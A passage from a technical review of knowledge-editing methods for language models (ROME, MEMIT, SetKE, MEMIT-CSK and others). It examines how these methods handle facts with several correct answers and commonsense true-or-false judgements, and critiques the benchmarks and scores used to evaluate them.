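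CounterFact is poorly suited to such tests because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. Duan and colleagues therefore used the knowledge base YAGO to build S²RKE, a dataset of 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They used it to compare six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each edit concerned a different subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN, a method that changes individual neurons, showed little difference, but they were generally less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to drop.

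To test whether later edits undo earlier ones, the team compared how the first edit in a sequence scored when the last edit concerned the same subject and when it concerned a different one. The first edit scored much lower when the subject was the same, as the ROME equations predict.

They also found that when MEMIT made two edits to one subject in GPT-J, the cosine similarity of the keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded less often than when the two edits had different subjects. This fits the shared-key explanation, but two facts about one person also have other things in common that could explain the result. A better test would compare pairs of different subjects whose keys vary in similarity.

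Two answers to the same question share a key but have contradictory targets, so interference between them should be at least as strong. This is an inference from the equations, since Duan and colleagues did not set out to test edits that share both subject and relation.

### Do more answers make editing harder?

Wei and colleagues studied edits that share a subject and relation. They first ran a pilot on 500 normal triples and 500 overlapping ones from CounterFact. ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored lower on the overlapping triples, except on MEND's generalization. They attribute the lower scores to overwriting, in which one edit replaces the value that another edit depends on.

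The pilot may be weak evidence about one-to-many facts. Wei and colleagues usually use "overlap" to mean that triples share a subject and relation, but only 315 of the 10,000 CounterFact records they counted are of this kind. If they drew the pilot from those records, at least 185 of its 500 overlapping triples must have overlapped in some other way. If they drew the 500 at random from all the overlapping records, only about 17 would have been one-to-many, and most of the rest would have been many-to-one facts, such as different landmarks in Paris.

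If the same rate held across all 21,919 CounterFact records, about 690 would be one-to-many, which is enough for the pilot. It is unclear from the description which records the pilot used.

If most of the overlapping triples were many-to-one, overwriting would be a strange explanation for the lower scores, because different landmarks have different keys. How common the objects are as words might matter more. Normal triples tend to have objects that few other records share, and these may be less common words. The efficacy score compares the probabilities of the new and old objects, so the new object can more easily score higher when the old one is improbable.

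The analysis by number of objects avoids the sampling problem because it uses EditSet, in which every question has several objects. Wei and colleagues edited 3,000 cases on GPT-2 XL and grouped them by number of objects. As the number rose, all the editors' locality scores improved, but their other scores fell. ROME and MEMIT declined sharply, while MEND and Wei and colleagues' own editor, SetKE, declined less.

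Wei and colleagues compare each new object only with the old object it replaces. All eight new objects can pass if each is more probable than its old counterpart, even if none has a high probability. Top-answer accuracy is a stricter score that would decline somewhat even without interference between edits, since only one of the eight can be the most probable answer. The decline in Wei and colleagues' score is therefore better evidence of interference than a drop in top-answer accuracy would be.

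In the sample record printed in the paper, the Byzantine Empire's continents change from Europe, Africa and Asia to Oceania, Antarctica and North America. The edit is meant to replace every old answer, so it provides no evidence about whether a model retains the other correct answers when one is edited. Testing that would require changing one continent and checking the other two, as in Wei and colleagues' own Roman Empire example.

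Wei and colleagues also looked for the neurons that contribute most to each answer, using 500 one-to-many cases and a GPT-2 model. Answers to the same question depended on many of the same neurons, while triples without this overlap did not show the same pattern. The researchers conclude that later edits to these neurons overwrite earlier ones. But shared neurons are expected, because the answers share a prompt. Yan and Jia's finding that MLPs promote several answers at once also supports this expectation. Shared neurons make overwriting possible, but they don't show that editing one answer erases the others.

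### A gap that exists before editing

The largest comparison of single-answer and many-answer facts comes from medicine. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) took triples from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and counted the documents in the PubMed research database that mention both the subject and the object of each triple. They called triples with fewer than ten such documents long-tail knowledge. They called a fact one-to-one if its subject had a single object under the relation, even if other subjects shared that object, and one-to-many if its subject had several. For example, hypertension is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. Of the long-tail triples, 90.4% were one-to-many.

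Before any editing, the models did much better on one-to-one facts. The accuracy of BioGPT-Large was about 116% higher on these than on one-to-many facts. On long-tail facts, the accuracy of BioMedLM, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on PubMed, was 42.19% higher. After editing with ROME, that lead shrank to 16.43%. (A lead of 116% can only be a relative difference, so the others presumably are too.)

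The scoring probably accounts for some of the original gap, which editing cannot have caused. Yi and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the one object in the triple being tested. If the test triple links hypertension with heart disease and the model answers "stroke", the answer counts as wrong. If three correct answers appear in separate test triples, the model's top answer can match only one of them, so its accuracy on this question cannot exceed one third. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's output is less likely to match the expected answer when several answers are correct.

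ROME then trains the model to give exactly the object that the test expects. This helps more on one-to-many facts, because the model may already have known another correct answer. The two leads imply that BioMedLM's accuracy on one-to-many facts grew by a factor about 1.22 times as large as the factor for one-to-one facts. The improvement might include newly learned facts, but it would also include cases in which "heart disease" simply replaced "stroke", which the test would count as gains.

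The edits in this study add true facts, so ideally the model would keep its other correct answers. Yi and colleagues use the usual edit scores, none of which measures whether it does. On the rarest facts, ROME scored 83.70% on locality and MEMIT scored 98.10%, but neither score measures whether the model still associates hypertension with stroke.

The remaining lead of 16.43% is also hard to interpret. It could mean that one-to-many facts are harder to edit, perhaps because other answers compete with the new one. On the rarest facts, ROME produced the new object for 98.02% of the edited prompts but only 68.42% of the paraphrases. The accuracy test's questions are also worded differently from the edit prompts. If the model still answers a reworded question with "stroke", the test counts the edit as failed, even though "stroke" is a correct answer. To separate failed edits from retained answers,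 researchers would have to record the model's answers and check them against the full answer set.

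## Can an edit change a whole set of answers at once?

Instead of swapping one object for another, an edit can swap one answer set for another. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, $(s, r, o \to o^*)$ then becomes

$$(s, r, O \to O^*)$$

Here $O$ is the answer set before the edit and $O^*$ is the set after it. In the Roman Empire example, {Europe, Asia} becomes {Africa, Asia}. Asia is in both sets, so keeping it is now part of the request.

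The two sets don't have to be the same size. *COMPKE* describes any such edit with three set operations. The edit adds the objects in $O^* \setminus O$ (here Africa), deletes those in $O \setminus O^*$ (Europe) and retains those in $O \cap O^*$ (Asia). An edit that only adds objects, as when Cohen and colleagues give someone another sibling, retains all of $O$.

The notation makes the request clear, but an editor also needs a loss that covers every member of $O^*$.

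### How SetKE computes an edit

SetKE is a variant of MEMIT. Instead of averaging separate targets for the new answers, it searches for one vector that suits all of them. It has four steps:

1. Match each new object to one of the model's predicted objects.
2. Add up the losses for all the new objects.
3. Find one change $\delta$ to the hidden state that makes this sum small.
4. Spread $\delta$ over several layers and update their output matrices with MEMIT's formula. In GPT-2 XL these are layers 13 to 17.

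The matching step comes from work on predicting sets, such as the objects in a photograph, where a network produces several predictions in no particular order. Each prediction must be paired with a correct answer before it can be scored. The Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955, finds the pairing that maximizes the total probability the predictions give to their paired answers. If there are more predictions than correct answers, the extra predictions are paired with blank targets, which add nothing to the total.

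In this invented example, the new objects are Africa, Asia and Oceania, and the model has three prediction slots. Each cell lists the values for slots 1, 2 and 3.

| Target | Probability | Cost after subtractions | Cost after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0, **0**, 0.2 |
| Asia | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | **0**, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Oceania | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, **0** |

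The algorithm first turns the probabilities into negative costs. It then subtracts each row's smallest cost from that row, and each column's smallest remaining cost from that column. The third column of the table shows the result. A zero marks a pairing that might be part of the best solution. Africa and Asia both have their only zero in slot 1, so there is no complete matching yet.

Two lines, one through slot 1 and one through the Oceania row, cover all the zeros. The algorithm subtracts the smallest uncovered cost, 0.1, from every uncovered cost and adds it where the two lines cross. Africa can now be paired with slot 2, Asia with slot 1 and Oceania with slot 3. The probabilities of these pairs add up to 0.9. Choosing the largest probability first would have paired Africa with slot 1 and given a total of only 0.8.

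After matching, SetKE minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{j} -\log \mathbb{P}_{h+\delta}\left[y_j \mid x\right] + D_{KL}\left(\mathbb{P}_{h+\delta}[\,\cdot \mid x'] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid x']\right)$$

Here $y_j$ are the new objects, $x$ is the edit prompt, and $h$ is the hidden state that $\delta$ changes. The last term is the same safeguard as in ROME, where $x'$ is a prompt such as "Roman Empire is a". A retained object such as Asia is also a target, so the edit supports it instead of displacing it.

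In the published equations, though, the matching has no effect on the edit. Every target has the same prompt and the same $\delta$, so the sum is always the losses for Africa, Asia and Oceania added together, whichever slots they occupy. Matching would matter if each slot had its own probabilities in the loss, as when a network predicts several objects in an image, but a language model given one prompt has just one distribution over the next token. The code might treat the slots differently.

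### Why a summed loss still gives one answer

A summed loss cannot make every answer nearly certain. Suppose there are $N$ new objects that begin with different tokens, and let $p_j$ be the probability of object $j$ after the edit prompt. These probabilities add up to at most 1. Ignoring the safeguard term, the editor has to

$$\text{minimise } -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_j \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \le 1$$

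The loss falls whenever any $p_j$ rises, so the best solution uses up all the probability. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each $p_j$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{p_j} + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}$$

With three objects, the loss is lowest when each gets a third of the probability. That minimum is $3\log 3$, or about 3.3, so the loss could never reach ROME's stopping threshold of 0.05.

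Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would return the same object every time, even if that object were only slightly more probable than the others. Random sampling would eventually produce all three, but three samples would include each object once only 22% of the time. Asking for a list might work better, since the model could suppress each answer after writing it, but the loss doesn't train this because it covers only the first answer after the prompt.

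Equal shares also erase the original differences in probability between answers. In the earlier apple example, red started at 0.40 and yellow at 0.20, and a summed loss over four colours would move both towards 0.25. The loss would also move the probability of any correct answer missing from the list towards zero.

*Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* takes a different approach to adding an answer. Its method, APP, gives an existing editor extra objectives that penalise making the original correct answers less likely or false answers more likely, and that maintain a margin between the two groups. The table compares what each objective would ideally do when the new colour is white.

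| Next word | Before | ROME | Summed loss | No original answer falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.02 | 0.950 | 0.25 | at most 0.10 |
| Red | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Green | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Yellow | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If red, green and yellow already have 90% of the probability and none of them is allowed to fall, white can get at most 10%. An edit therefore can't both make the new answer prominent and leave the old ones as they were. APP's objectives are penalties, so in practice it can raise the new answer somewhat by lowering the old ones somewhat.

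Another option is to use the whole list as one long answer, such as "Africa, Asia". Its probability is a product:

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{Africa, Asia}] = \mathbb{P}[\text{Africa}] \times \mathbb{P}[\text{Asia} \mid \text{Africa,}]$$

Both factors can be close to 1 because the two names no longer compete for the same position. But the model learns a fixed order, with Asia after Africa, and may rarely output Asia first.

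### SetKE's results

Wei and colleagues tested SetKE on the 31-relation part of EditSet, in which 22,770 of the edit prompts have exactly three objects and only 687 have eight or more. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which include paraphrases and questions about neighbouring subjects. These are the scores for 10,000 edits on GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
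|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 35.93 | 35.86 | 55.29 | 40.65 |
| MEMIT | 61.12 | 55.07 | 54.11 | 56.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.66 | 50.97 | 51.24 | 55.18 |
| ROME | 75.27 | 73.58 | 53.62 | 65.89 |
| MEND | 89.58 | 81.58 | 18.52 | 38.75 |
| SetKE | 95.90 | 91.68 | 54.14 | 75.28 |

SetKE's efficacy is 20.63 points above ROME's. MEND comes closer to SetKE's efficacy but does far more damage to neighbouring facts. The ranking of ROME and MEMIT also makes sense, because Wei and colleagues set the batch size to the number of objects in each case. MEMIT would have averaged the targets for one question, while ROME would have written them one after another and left the last one in place.

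SetKE's locality of 54 on EditSet is lower than the 75.4 that ROME scored for single edits on CounterFact, but the results include no unedited model, so we can't tell how much SetKE lowered locality. KN had the lowest efficacy and the highest locality, which suggests that it changed little and that an unedited GPT-2 XL might also score around 55. If so, SetKE did almost no harm to the neighbouring facts.

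The efficacy score only compares each new object with the old one it replaces and averages the results. A score of 95.90 could therefore come from a model that gives each new object a third of the probability and always answers with the same one.

The score couldn't measure whether a model retained old answers, even if an edit was meant to keep some of them. In the Roman Empire edit, the test for Asia would be $\mathbb{P}[\text{Asia}] > \mathbb{P}[\text{Asia}]$, which is false for every model, so a retained answer would count as a failure. The sample record avoids this problem because it replaces every old answer.

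### Separate objects or one long string

On GPT-J, Wei and colleagues compared separate objects with a single string that joins them all. They made 7,500 edits with each format.

| Editor | Efficacy, separate | Efficacy, joined | Generalization, separate | Generalization, joined | Locality, separate | Locality, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 67.51 | 82.31 | 56.04 | 64.00 | 47.71 | 40.34 |
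| ROME | 80.54 | 85.86 | 79.90 | 82.57 | 39.21 | 39.71 |
| MEND | 91.33 | 67.64 | 82.60 | 63.37 | 17.52 | 25.56 |
| SetKE | 90.08 | 89.43 | 90.76 | 68.68 | 53.77 | 40.52 |

Joining the objects raised efficacy by about 15 points for MEMIT and 5 for ROME. Wei and colleagues suggest that optimising all the objects together reduces overwriting. The equations support this explanation, because a single string has a single target vector, which leaves no separate targets to average or overwrite. However, the scores may not be fully comparable. If the joined format compares whole strings, its score measures whether one list is more probable than another, rather than whether each new object is more probable than the one it replaces.

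SetKE's efficacy barely changed, but its generalization fell by 22 points. The paraphrases may be part of the reason, since some ask for "one of the continents", which is awkward to answer with a list. But ROME's generalization rose slightly on the same format, so awkward wording can't explain the whole drop.

Wei and colleagues present this comparison as evidence for the matching step. The comparison can't isolate that step, because the joined format also removes the summed loss. A better test would keep the summed loss and pair the objects at random. If the published equations describe the code, random pairing wouldn't change the scores.

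The table hints that the shared vector is what helps. SetKE leads MEMIT by almost 35 points on generalization when the objects are separate. When they are joined into one string, which leaves nothing to match or sum, the two methods are within 5 points of each other on generalization and have nearly the same locality.

Handling sets well can't be the only reason SetKE outperforms ROME, because SetKE also beat ROME on 3,000 edits from CounterFact, where each record has only one new object. Its efficacy there was 70.53, against 56.67 for ROME. That lead more likely comes from differences in settings or in how the two methods handle thousands of edits.

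### One vector for several answers in other editors

Before SetKE, *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed Multi-Label Edit, which gives MEMIT three correct objects as a joint target. The paper's test also comes closer to measuring retention than SetKE's does.

The test edits the model twice, first changing one correct object to a false one and then changing it back. Ideally, this returns the model to its original state. Li and colleagues then counted how many of the question's other correct objects had become less probable than in the original model. The edited object is related in meaning to the other correct objects in the easy version of the test, but not in the hard version.

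| Model and version | Less probable after ROME | After MEMIT | After MEMIT with joint target | Edit success, MEMIT | Edit success, joint target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, easy | 67.4% | 50.0% | 4.7% | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, hard | 74.4% | 53.4% | 2.7% | 88.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-J, easy | 67.4% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 99.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-J, hard | 79.0% | 72.0% | 3.8% | 99.7% | 80.3% |

These figures confirm that editing one answer usually makes the others less likely, at least with ROME. However, they include any fall, however small. Random drift would make half of the answers less probable, so MEMIT's 50.0% on GPT-2 XL is not evidence of systematic loss. An edit leaves only a few percent of the probability for the other answers, but those that started out very improbable can still become more likely. Li and colleagues found that this happens more when the answers are similar in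 meaning to the edited object.

The joint target almost eliminates the losses, but it lowers edit success, by as much as 19 points in one of the four tests. Some of the benefit is built in, because the edit is optimized to raise the probability of three correct objects and the test then checks correct objects. The test would be more informative if it used questions with more than three answers and scored only the answers the editor had not targeted.

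Both of these studies used old, small models. SetKE's tests used two GPT-2 models, with 0.76 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. APP's largest model was LLaMA-2 with 13 billion. Later editing papers such as *MetaKE* (2026) cite SetKE, but no one seems to have published a replication of it on a newer model.

The nearest evidence comes from *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025), which edited 100 facts at once in Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters). It used two datasets with the same relations and objects. In one, all 100 facts were about "John Smith", and in the other, each fact was about a different person.

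MEMIT's efficacy was 99% to 100% with different people but only 27% to 38% with John Smith. MEMIT-Merge searches for one vector per subject by adding up the log losses, much as SetKE does but without any matching, and it raised the John Smith figures to between 51% and 71%. The abstract mentions success rates above 90%, which must refer to smaller batches. (MEMIT itself was already below 50% with ten facts.)

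These facts had different relations, such as John Smith's father and his doctoral advisor. Each fact has its own prompt, so the $1/N$ limit doesn't apply, and one vector could in principle make all 100 answers nearly certain. With several answers to the same question, the limit would apply, and it would still be difficult to fit all the answers into one vector.

The study also helps to show that the keys cause the interference, a question Duan and colleagues could not settle. In "John Smith's father is", the subject comes first, so the keys for all facts about John Smith are identical. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes before the subject and changes the key. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dong and colleagues found that edits succeeded more often as the average distance between keys grew. Rewording can't separate the keys of two answers to the same question, because the answers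 share the entire prompt.

### Questions that depend on the edited set

COMPKE tests set edits indirectly, through questions that combine several facts. It has 11,924 questions built from 37 Wikidata relations, and 9,697 involve a single edit. Most require three reasoning steps, which can include finding what two sets have in common, merging two sets or filtering a set by a condition.

In the filming-location example, the question is where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. The edit changes the locations for *Christine* from {Los Angeles} to {San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York}. *Pacific Heights* was filmed in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the correct answer changes from {Los Angeles} to {San Francisco, Los Angeles}.

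Unlike EditSet, COMPKE scores added and retained answers separately. Write $A$ and $A^*$ for the correct answers to the question before and after the edit, and $M$ for the answers that the edited model gives:

$$\text{Added} = \frac{|M \cap (A^* \setminus A)|}{|A^* \setminus A|}, \qquad \text{Retained} = \frac{|M \cap (A^* \cap A)|}{|A^* \cap A|}$$

In the example, the added score depends on San Francisco and the retained score on Los Angeles. The table gives some of the results in percent. MeLLo and PokeMQA store the edits in an external memory and retrieve them when they are relevant to a question, without changing the model's weights.

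| Model | Editor | Added, 1 edit | Retained, 1 edit | Added, 3,000 edits | Retained, 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MEMIT | 21.0 | 23.9 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 29.4 | 27.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ROME | 7.4 | 24.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 4.9 | 33.2 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MeLLo | 49.2 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | PokeMQA | 36.6 | 42.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 |

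(The abstract credits MeLLo with 39.47 on GPT-4o mini, but in the results that is PokeMQA's average. MeLLo's is 23.63.)

No combination reached 50% on either score. After 3,000 edits, MEMIT scored close to zero on the Qwen models, and *COMPKE* reports that models edited this heavily often produced gibberish. On Llama, MEMIT's scores hardly changed between one edit and 3,000, staying at about 5% for added answers and around 30% for retained ones. The edits probably had little effect and the model kept giving its old answers, in which case the retention score is weak evidence that MEMIT can add new answers without losing the old ones.

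Low retention scores are also ambiguous. The benchmark includes only facts that GPT-3.5 could recall, and a smaller model might not have known them or might have failed to combine them even before the edit. Measuring how much the edit destroyed would require each model's score on the same questions before editing.

High scores can also mislead, because neither formula penalises wrong answers. After one MEMIT edit, Qwen2.5-3B was asked which institutions both Ted Schroeder and Laurene Powell Jobs had attended. The right answer was the Wharton School. It named the Wharton School and the University of Cambridge, which was the new list for Schroeder, and still got full marks for the added answer. COMPKE concludes that this kind of overfitting inflates the added score. Overfitting can also inflate the retained score on questions about what two sets have in common. Every correct answer to such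 a question belongs to the edited set, so a model that repeats the whole set scores 100% on both measures without comparing the two sets.

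## Do the methods work if commonsense is turned into true-or-false judgements?

An editing method doesn't have to handle several answers at once if each answer gets its own question. Gupta and colleagues did this in the first direct test of causal tracing and MEMIT on commonsense, by having the model judge whole statements True or False.

They object to completion because a model's top answer reveals little about how well it understands an event with many good completions. A model that completes "People eat" with "rice" may or may not accept "bread", and it may also accept "gravel". Asking the model to judge whether each sentence is plausible tests all three.

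### One question becomes many

The statements come from two datasets of short subject-verb-object sentences. PEP3k has 3,062 statements about physical events that are plausible or implausible, whether or not they are common. 20Q has 5,096 statements that crowd workers wrote while playing twenty questions. GPT-3 rewrote the originals that were fragments, such as "man swallow paintball", as proper sentences. The models were GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, and a model's answer was whichever of "True" and "False" it gave the higher probability.

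"People eat rice" and "People eat bread" are now separate prompts, so the model can give True a probability near 1 for both. If we write the judgements as triples, the subject is the whole statement and the object is either True or False. This is an extreme case of the many-to-one relations that suit ROME and MEMIT, with thousands of subjects and only two objects.

Tracing becomes simpler too. If a model gives almost all of its probability to the two labels, then

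$$\mathbb{P}[\text{True}] \approx 1 - \mathbb{P}[\text{False}], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{IE}_{\text{True}} \approx -\,\text{IE}_{\text{False}}$$

A true-or-false judgement has only one right answer, so restoring a state can't bring back a different right answer unnoticed. The logit difference is also easy to define, because the logit to subtract is that of the opposite judgement.

Even the very high target probabilities used in editing stop being a problem with true-or-false judgements, because the only answer they displace is the wrong verdict. In one test on GPT-2 Large, the search for an edit's target stopped as soon as the correct verdict reached a set probability. Raising that probability from 70% to 90% increased the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 53.95% to 90.79%.

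### Tracing before and after fine-tuning

Without training for this task, GPT-2 XL performs at about chance. Its accuracy was 51.30% on 306 PEP3k validation statements and 51.87% on 507 from 20Q. Correcting for the model's general preference for one label barely helped (52.94% on PEP3k). The causal traces were chaotic and showed no localization.

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to judge statements true or false, using 1,225 other statements for PEP3k and 2,006 for 20Q. Accuracy on the validation statements rose to 77.12% for PEP3k and 73.96% for 20Q. The causal traces now had a distinct pattern and much larger effects.

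They had expected this, because a model that is close to random on clean prompts will also be close to random on damaged ones, which leaves little for a restored state to repair. A rough calculation shows how serious the problem is. Suppose a model knows the verdict for a share $k$ of the statements and guesses the rest, so that its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

An accuracy of 51.30% gives $k = 0.026$. Tracing uses only statements that the model judged correctly, and about 95% of those judgements would be lucky guesses. After fine-tuning, $k$ is 0.54 and the share of lucky guesses falls to about 30%.

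The 2022 experiments also used only correct answers, but there the filter was better at excluding lucky guesses. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* counts 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, and a model is unlikely to pick the right word from a vocabulary of about 50,000 by luck. With only two labels to choose from, it will do so half the time. The untuned model's chaotic traces are therefore no evidence that its commonsense knowledge is spread out, because they would look much the same if it had plenty of localized knowledge but could not express it as a true-or-false judgement.

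A verdict depends on every part of the statement, so the experimenters added noise to the subject, the verb and the object in turn. Restoring a state helped most at the last token of whichever word they had damaged, and in fairly early layers. (States at the end of the prompt also had large effects in late layers, as one would expect.) For PEP3k, the effects at the damaged word peaked at these layers:

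| Damaged word | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | 5 |
| Verb | 4 | 5 |
| Object | 12 | 12 |

When Gupta and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, the effects in the early layers shrank, so the information seems to pass through the early MLPs. In the 2022 traces of the same model, the average effect peaked at layer 15. Gupta and colleagues conclude that commonsense judgements depend on earlier MLP layers than encyclopedic facts do.

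Later work has treated that contrast as a fact about knowledge. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes commonsense knowledge as more prevalent in the early layers and encyclopedic knowledge as typically found in the middle ones. But the experiments don't establish that the kind of knowledge explains the difference, because they also used true-or-false judgements instead of the completions in the 2022 traces, and a fine-tuned model instead of an untuned one. Any of these three changes could have moved the peak. A fair comparison would fine-tune GPT-2 XL to judge statements like "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and trace those. The gap is also smaller for the object, which peaks at layer 12, than for the subject and verb. The location may depend on the format too, since *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024), which traced longer phrases, reports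 that commonsense is dispersed over MLP and attention layers.

### How MEMIT-CSK works

MEMIT-CSK writes a verdict into the fine-tuned model much as MEMIT writes a city, but with two more choices.

The first new choice is where in the sentence to edit. MEMIT always edits at the last token of the subject, while MEMIT-CSK can also edit at the last token of the verb or the object.

The second is which layers to edit. MEMIT takes the layer with the highest indirect effect and the four before it, which ignores how large the effects are in those four. MEMIT-CSK also considers the window with the highest average effect. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the effects in the first eight layers are

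$$0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.3$$

The peak is at layer 5, so MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5, where the average is 0.22. The average is higher, at 0.38, across layers 4 to 8. MEMIT-CSK tries both windows, along with shorter windows and windows shifted by one layer, and keeps whichever scores best on the validation statements.

On those statements, MEMIT-CSK raised GPT-2 XL's score from MEMIT's 90.51 to 95.09 on PEP3k and from 90.32 to 92.31 on 20Q. The PEP3k gain came from editing the verb instead of the subject. On 20Q the subject remained the best token to edit, so the gain came from editing different layers. Both sets are small, and the gains amount to only about 14 statements on PEP3k and 10 on 20Q. MEMIT-CSK also had an advantage because its scores were the best from a search on the same data. On new PEP3k statements, however, editing the verb still beat editing the subject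 by 7 points.

Tracing was only a loose guide to the final settings. For the object on PEP3k, the trace peaked at layer 12, but the best edit used layers 3 to 5. Those layers were candidates only because the object's trace had a second, smaller peak in the early layers. For the verb, the trace peaked at layer 5 and the best edit used layers 6 to 8. This agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for encyclopedic facts, which was partly why Gupta and colleagues searched so widely.

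### How many mistakes did the edits fix?

The main test used new statements, 1,531 from PEP3k and 2,548 from 20Q, with the settings fixed in advance. The editor received the statements the model had judged wrongly, along with the correct labels. The scores therefore measure whether an editor can correct known mistakes without causing new ones, not whether a model can judge statements it has never seen.

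Two baselines fine-tuned the model further to repair its mistakes. One ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, and the other stopped at the point that gave the best score on the test statements. The results for GPT-2 XL are percentages, and the F1 score here is almost the same as accuracy.

| Method | PEP3k: F1 | Mistakes fixed | Right verdicts lost | 20Q: F1 | Mistakes fixed | Right verdicts lost |
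|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.47 | – | – | 75.77 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, best stopping point | 80.93 | 50.83 | 9.82 | 77.36 | 30.97 | 7.80 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.89 | 98.89 | 55.25 | 48.02 | 88.63 | 64.96 |
| Subject edit | 84.72 | 77.22 | 12.98 | 86.46 | 65.73 | 6.90 |
| Verb edit | 91.90 | 88.33 | 7.00 | 79.03 | 35.91 | 7.11 |
| Object edit | 86.69 | 72.78 | 8.97 | 88.09 | 76.60 | 8.21 |

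Based on the percentages, the verb edit on PEP3k corrected about 318 of 360 mistakes and made about 82 of 1,171 correct verdicts wrong. Fine-tuning for a fixed length corrected nearly all the mistakes but made more than half of the correct verdicts wrong.

MEMIT-CSK beat the better baseline by 10.97 points on PEP3k and 10.73 on 20Q. The 20Q figure is slightly generous because it uses the object edit, which did best on the new statements. The subject edit had done best on the validation statements, and using it would have given a lead of 9.10. The comparison also favoured the baseline in one respect, because its stopping point was chosen using the test data. Results on GPT-2 Large were similar, with MEMIT-CSK scoring 89.08 against 80.92 on PEP3k and 84.61 against 76.45 on 20Q.

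The baselines appear to have been trained only on statements the model misjudged. Also training them on statements the model already judged correctly would probably have preserved more of those correct judgements and made the baselines harder to beat.

### Do verdicts on other objects survive?

If an edit teaches a model that people don't eat gravel, the model should still accept that they eat rice. Gupta and colleagues built a probe set to look for such side effects, using statements that both models had misjudged, 265 from PEP3k and 381 from 20Q. GPT-3 wrote up to five variants of each statement for each type of test.

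One type keeps the subject and verb but changes the object, as when "Soil absorbs oil" becomes "Soil absorbs fire". Another changes only the subject ("Rocks absorb oil"). The score is the percentage of these verdicts that stayed the same after the edits. For GPT-2 XL:

| Dataset and method | Edited verdicts corrected | Unchanged with another object | Unchanged with another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
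| PEP3k, subject edit | 72.08 | 64.15 | 81.21 |
| PEP3k, verb edit | 87.92 | 57.06 | 59.24 |
| PEP3k, object edit | 75.47 | 57.82 | 58.11 |
| PEP3k, fine-tuning (best stop) | 39.63 | 76.98 | 77.21 |
| 20Q, subject edit | 61.94 | 71.00 | 87.22 |
| 20Q, verb edit | 35.70 | 83.21 | 90.18 |
| 20Q, object edit | 72.18 | 92.26 | 76.24 |
| 20Q, fine-tuning (best stop) | 21.52 | 86.89 | 87.01 |

The PEP3k figures are poor. The verb edit, which had the best F1 score on this dataset, left 57.06% of the judgements unchanged, compared with the 50% expected if every judgement were replaced by a coin toss. The object edit did much better on 20Q, correcting 72.18% of the mistakes and leaving 92.26% of the judgements on other objects unchanged. The verb edit left 83.21% unchanged on 20Q, but this is less impressive because it corrected only about a third of its targets.

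Much of this follows from the keys, which depend only on the words up to the edited token. "Soil absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs fire" have the same key at "Soil" and the same key at "absorbs", so an edit at either word adds the same vector to the MLP's output for both statements. Later layers can still process the statements differently, but only an edit at the object, where the keys differ, can change the MLP's output differently for each.

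Object edits should therefore do the least damage to verdicts on other objects. They did, except in GPT-2 XL on PEP3k. MEMIT is built to write many edits together, so some verdicts there may have changed because of edits to other statements. In GPT-2 Large, object edits left 85.32% of verdicts unchanged on 20Q and 73.28% on PEP3k, where the verb edit left only 48.06% unchanged.

The synonym tests also suggest that the edits attach a verdict to a particular word more than to the idea that the statement expresses. After an object edit on PEP3k, GPT-2 XL gave the new verdict for 57.52% of variants with a synonym for the subject, such as "Dirt absorbs oil". It did so for only 27.86% of variants with a synonym for the object, such as "Soil absorbs grease", hardly more than the 23.30% before any edit. Subject edits failed in the same way on synonyms for the subject. If "oil" now pushes the model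 towards True, the model will be more likely to judge "Dirt absorbs oil" correctly, but also more likely to accept a false statement about oil.

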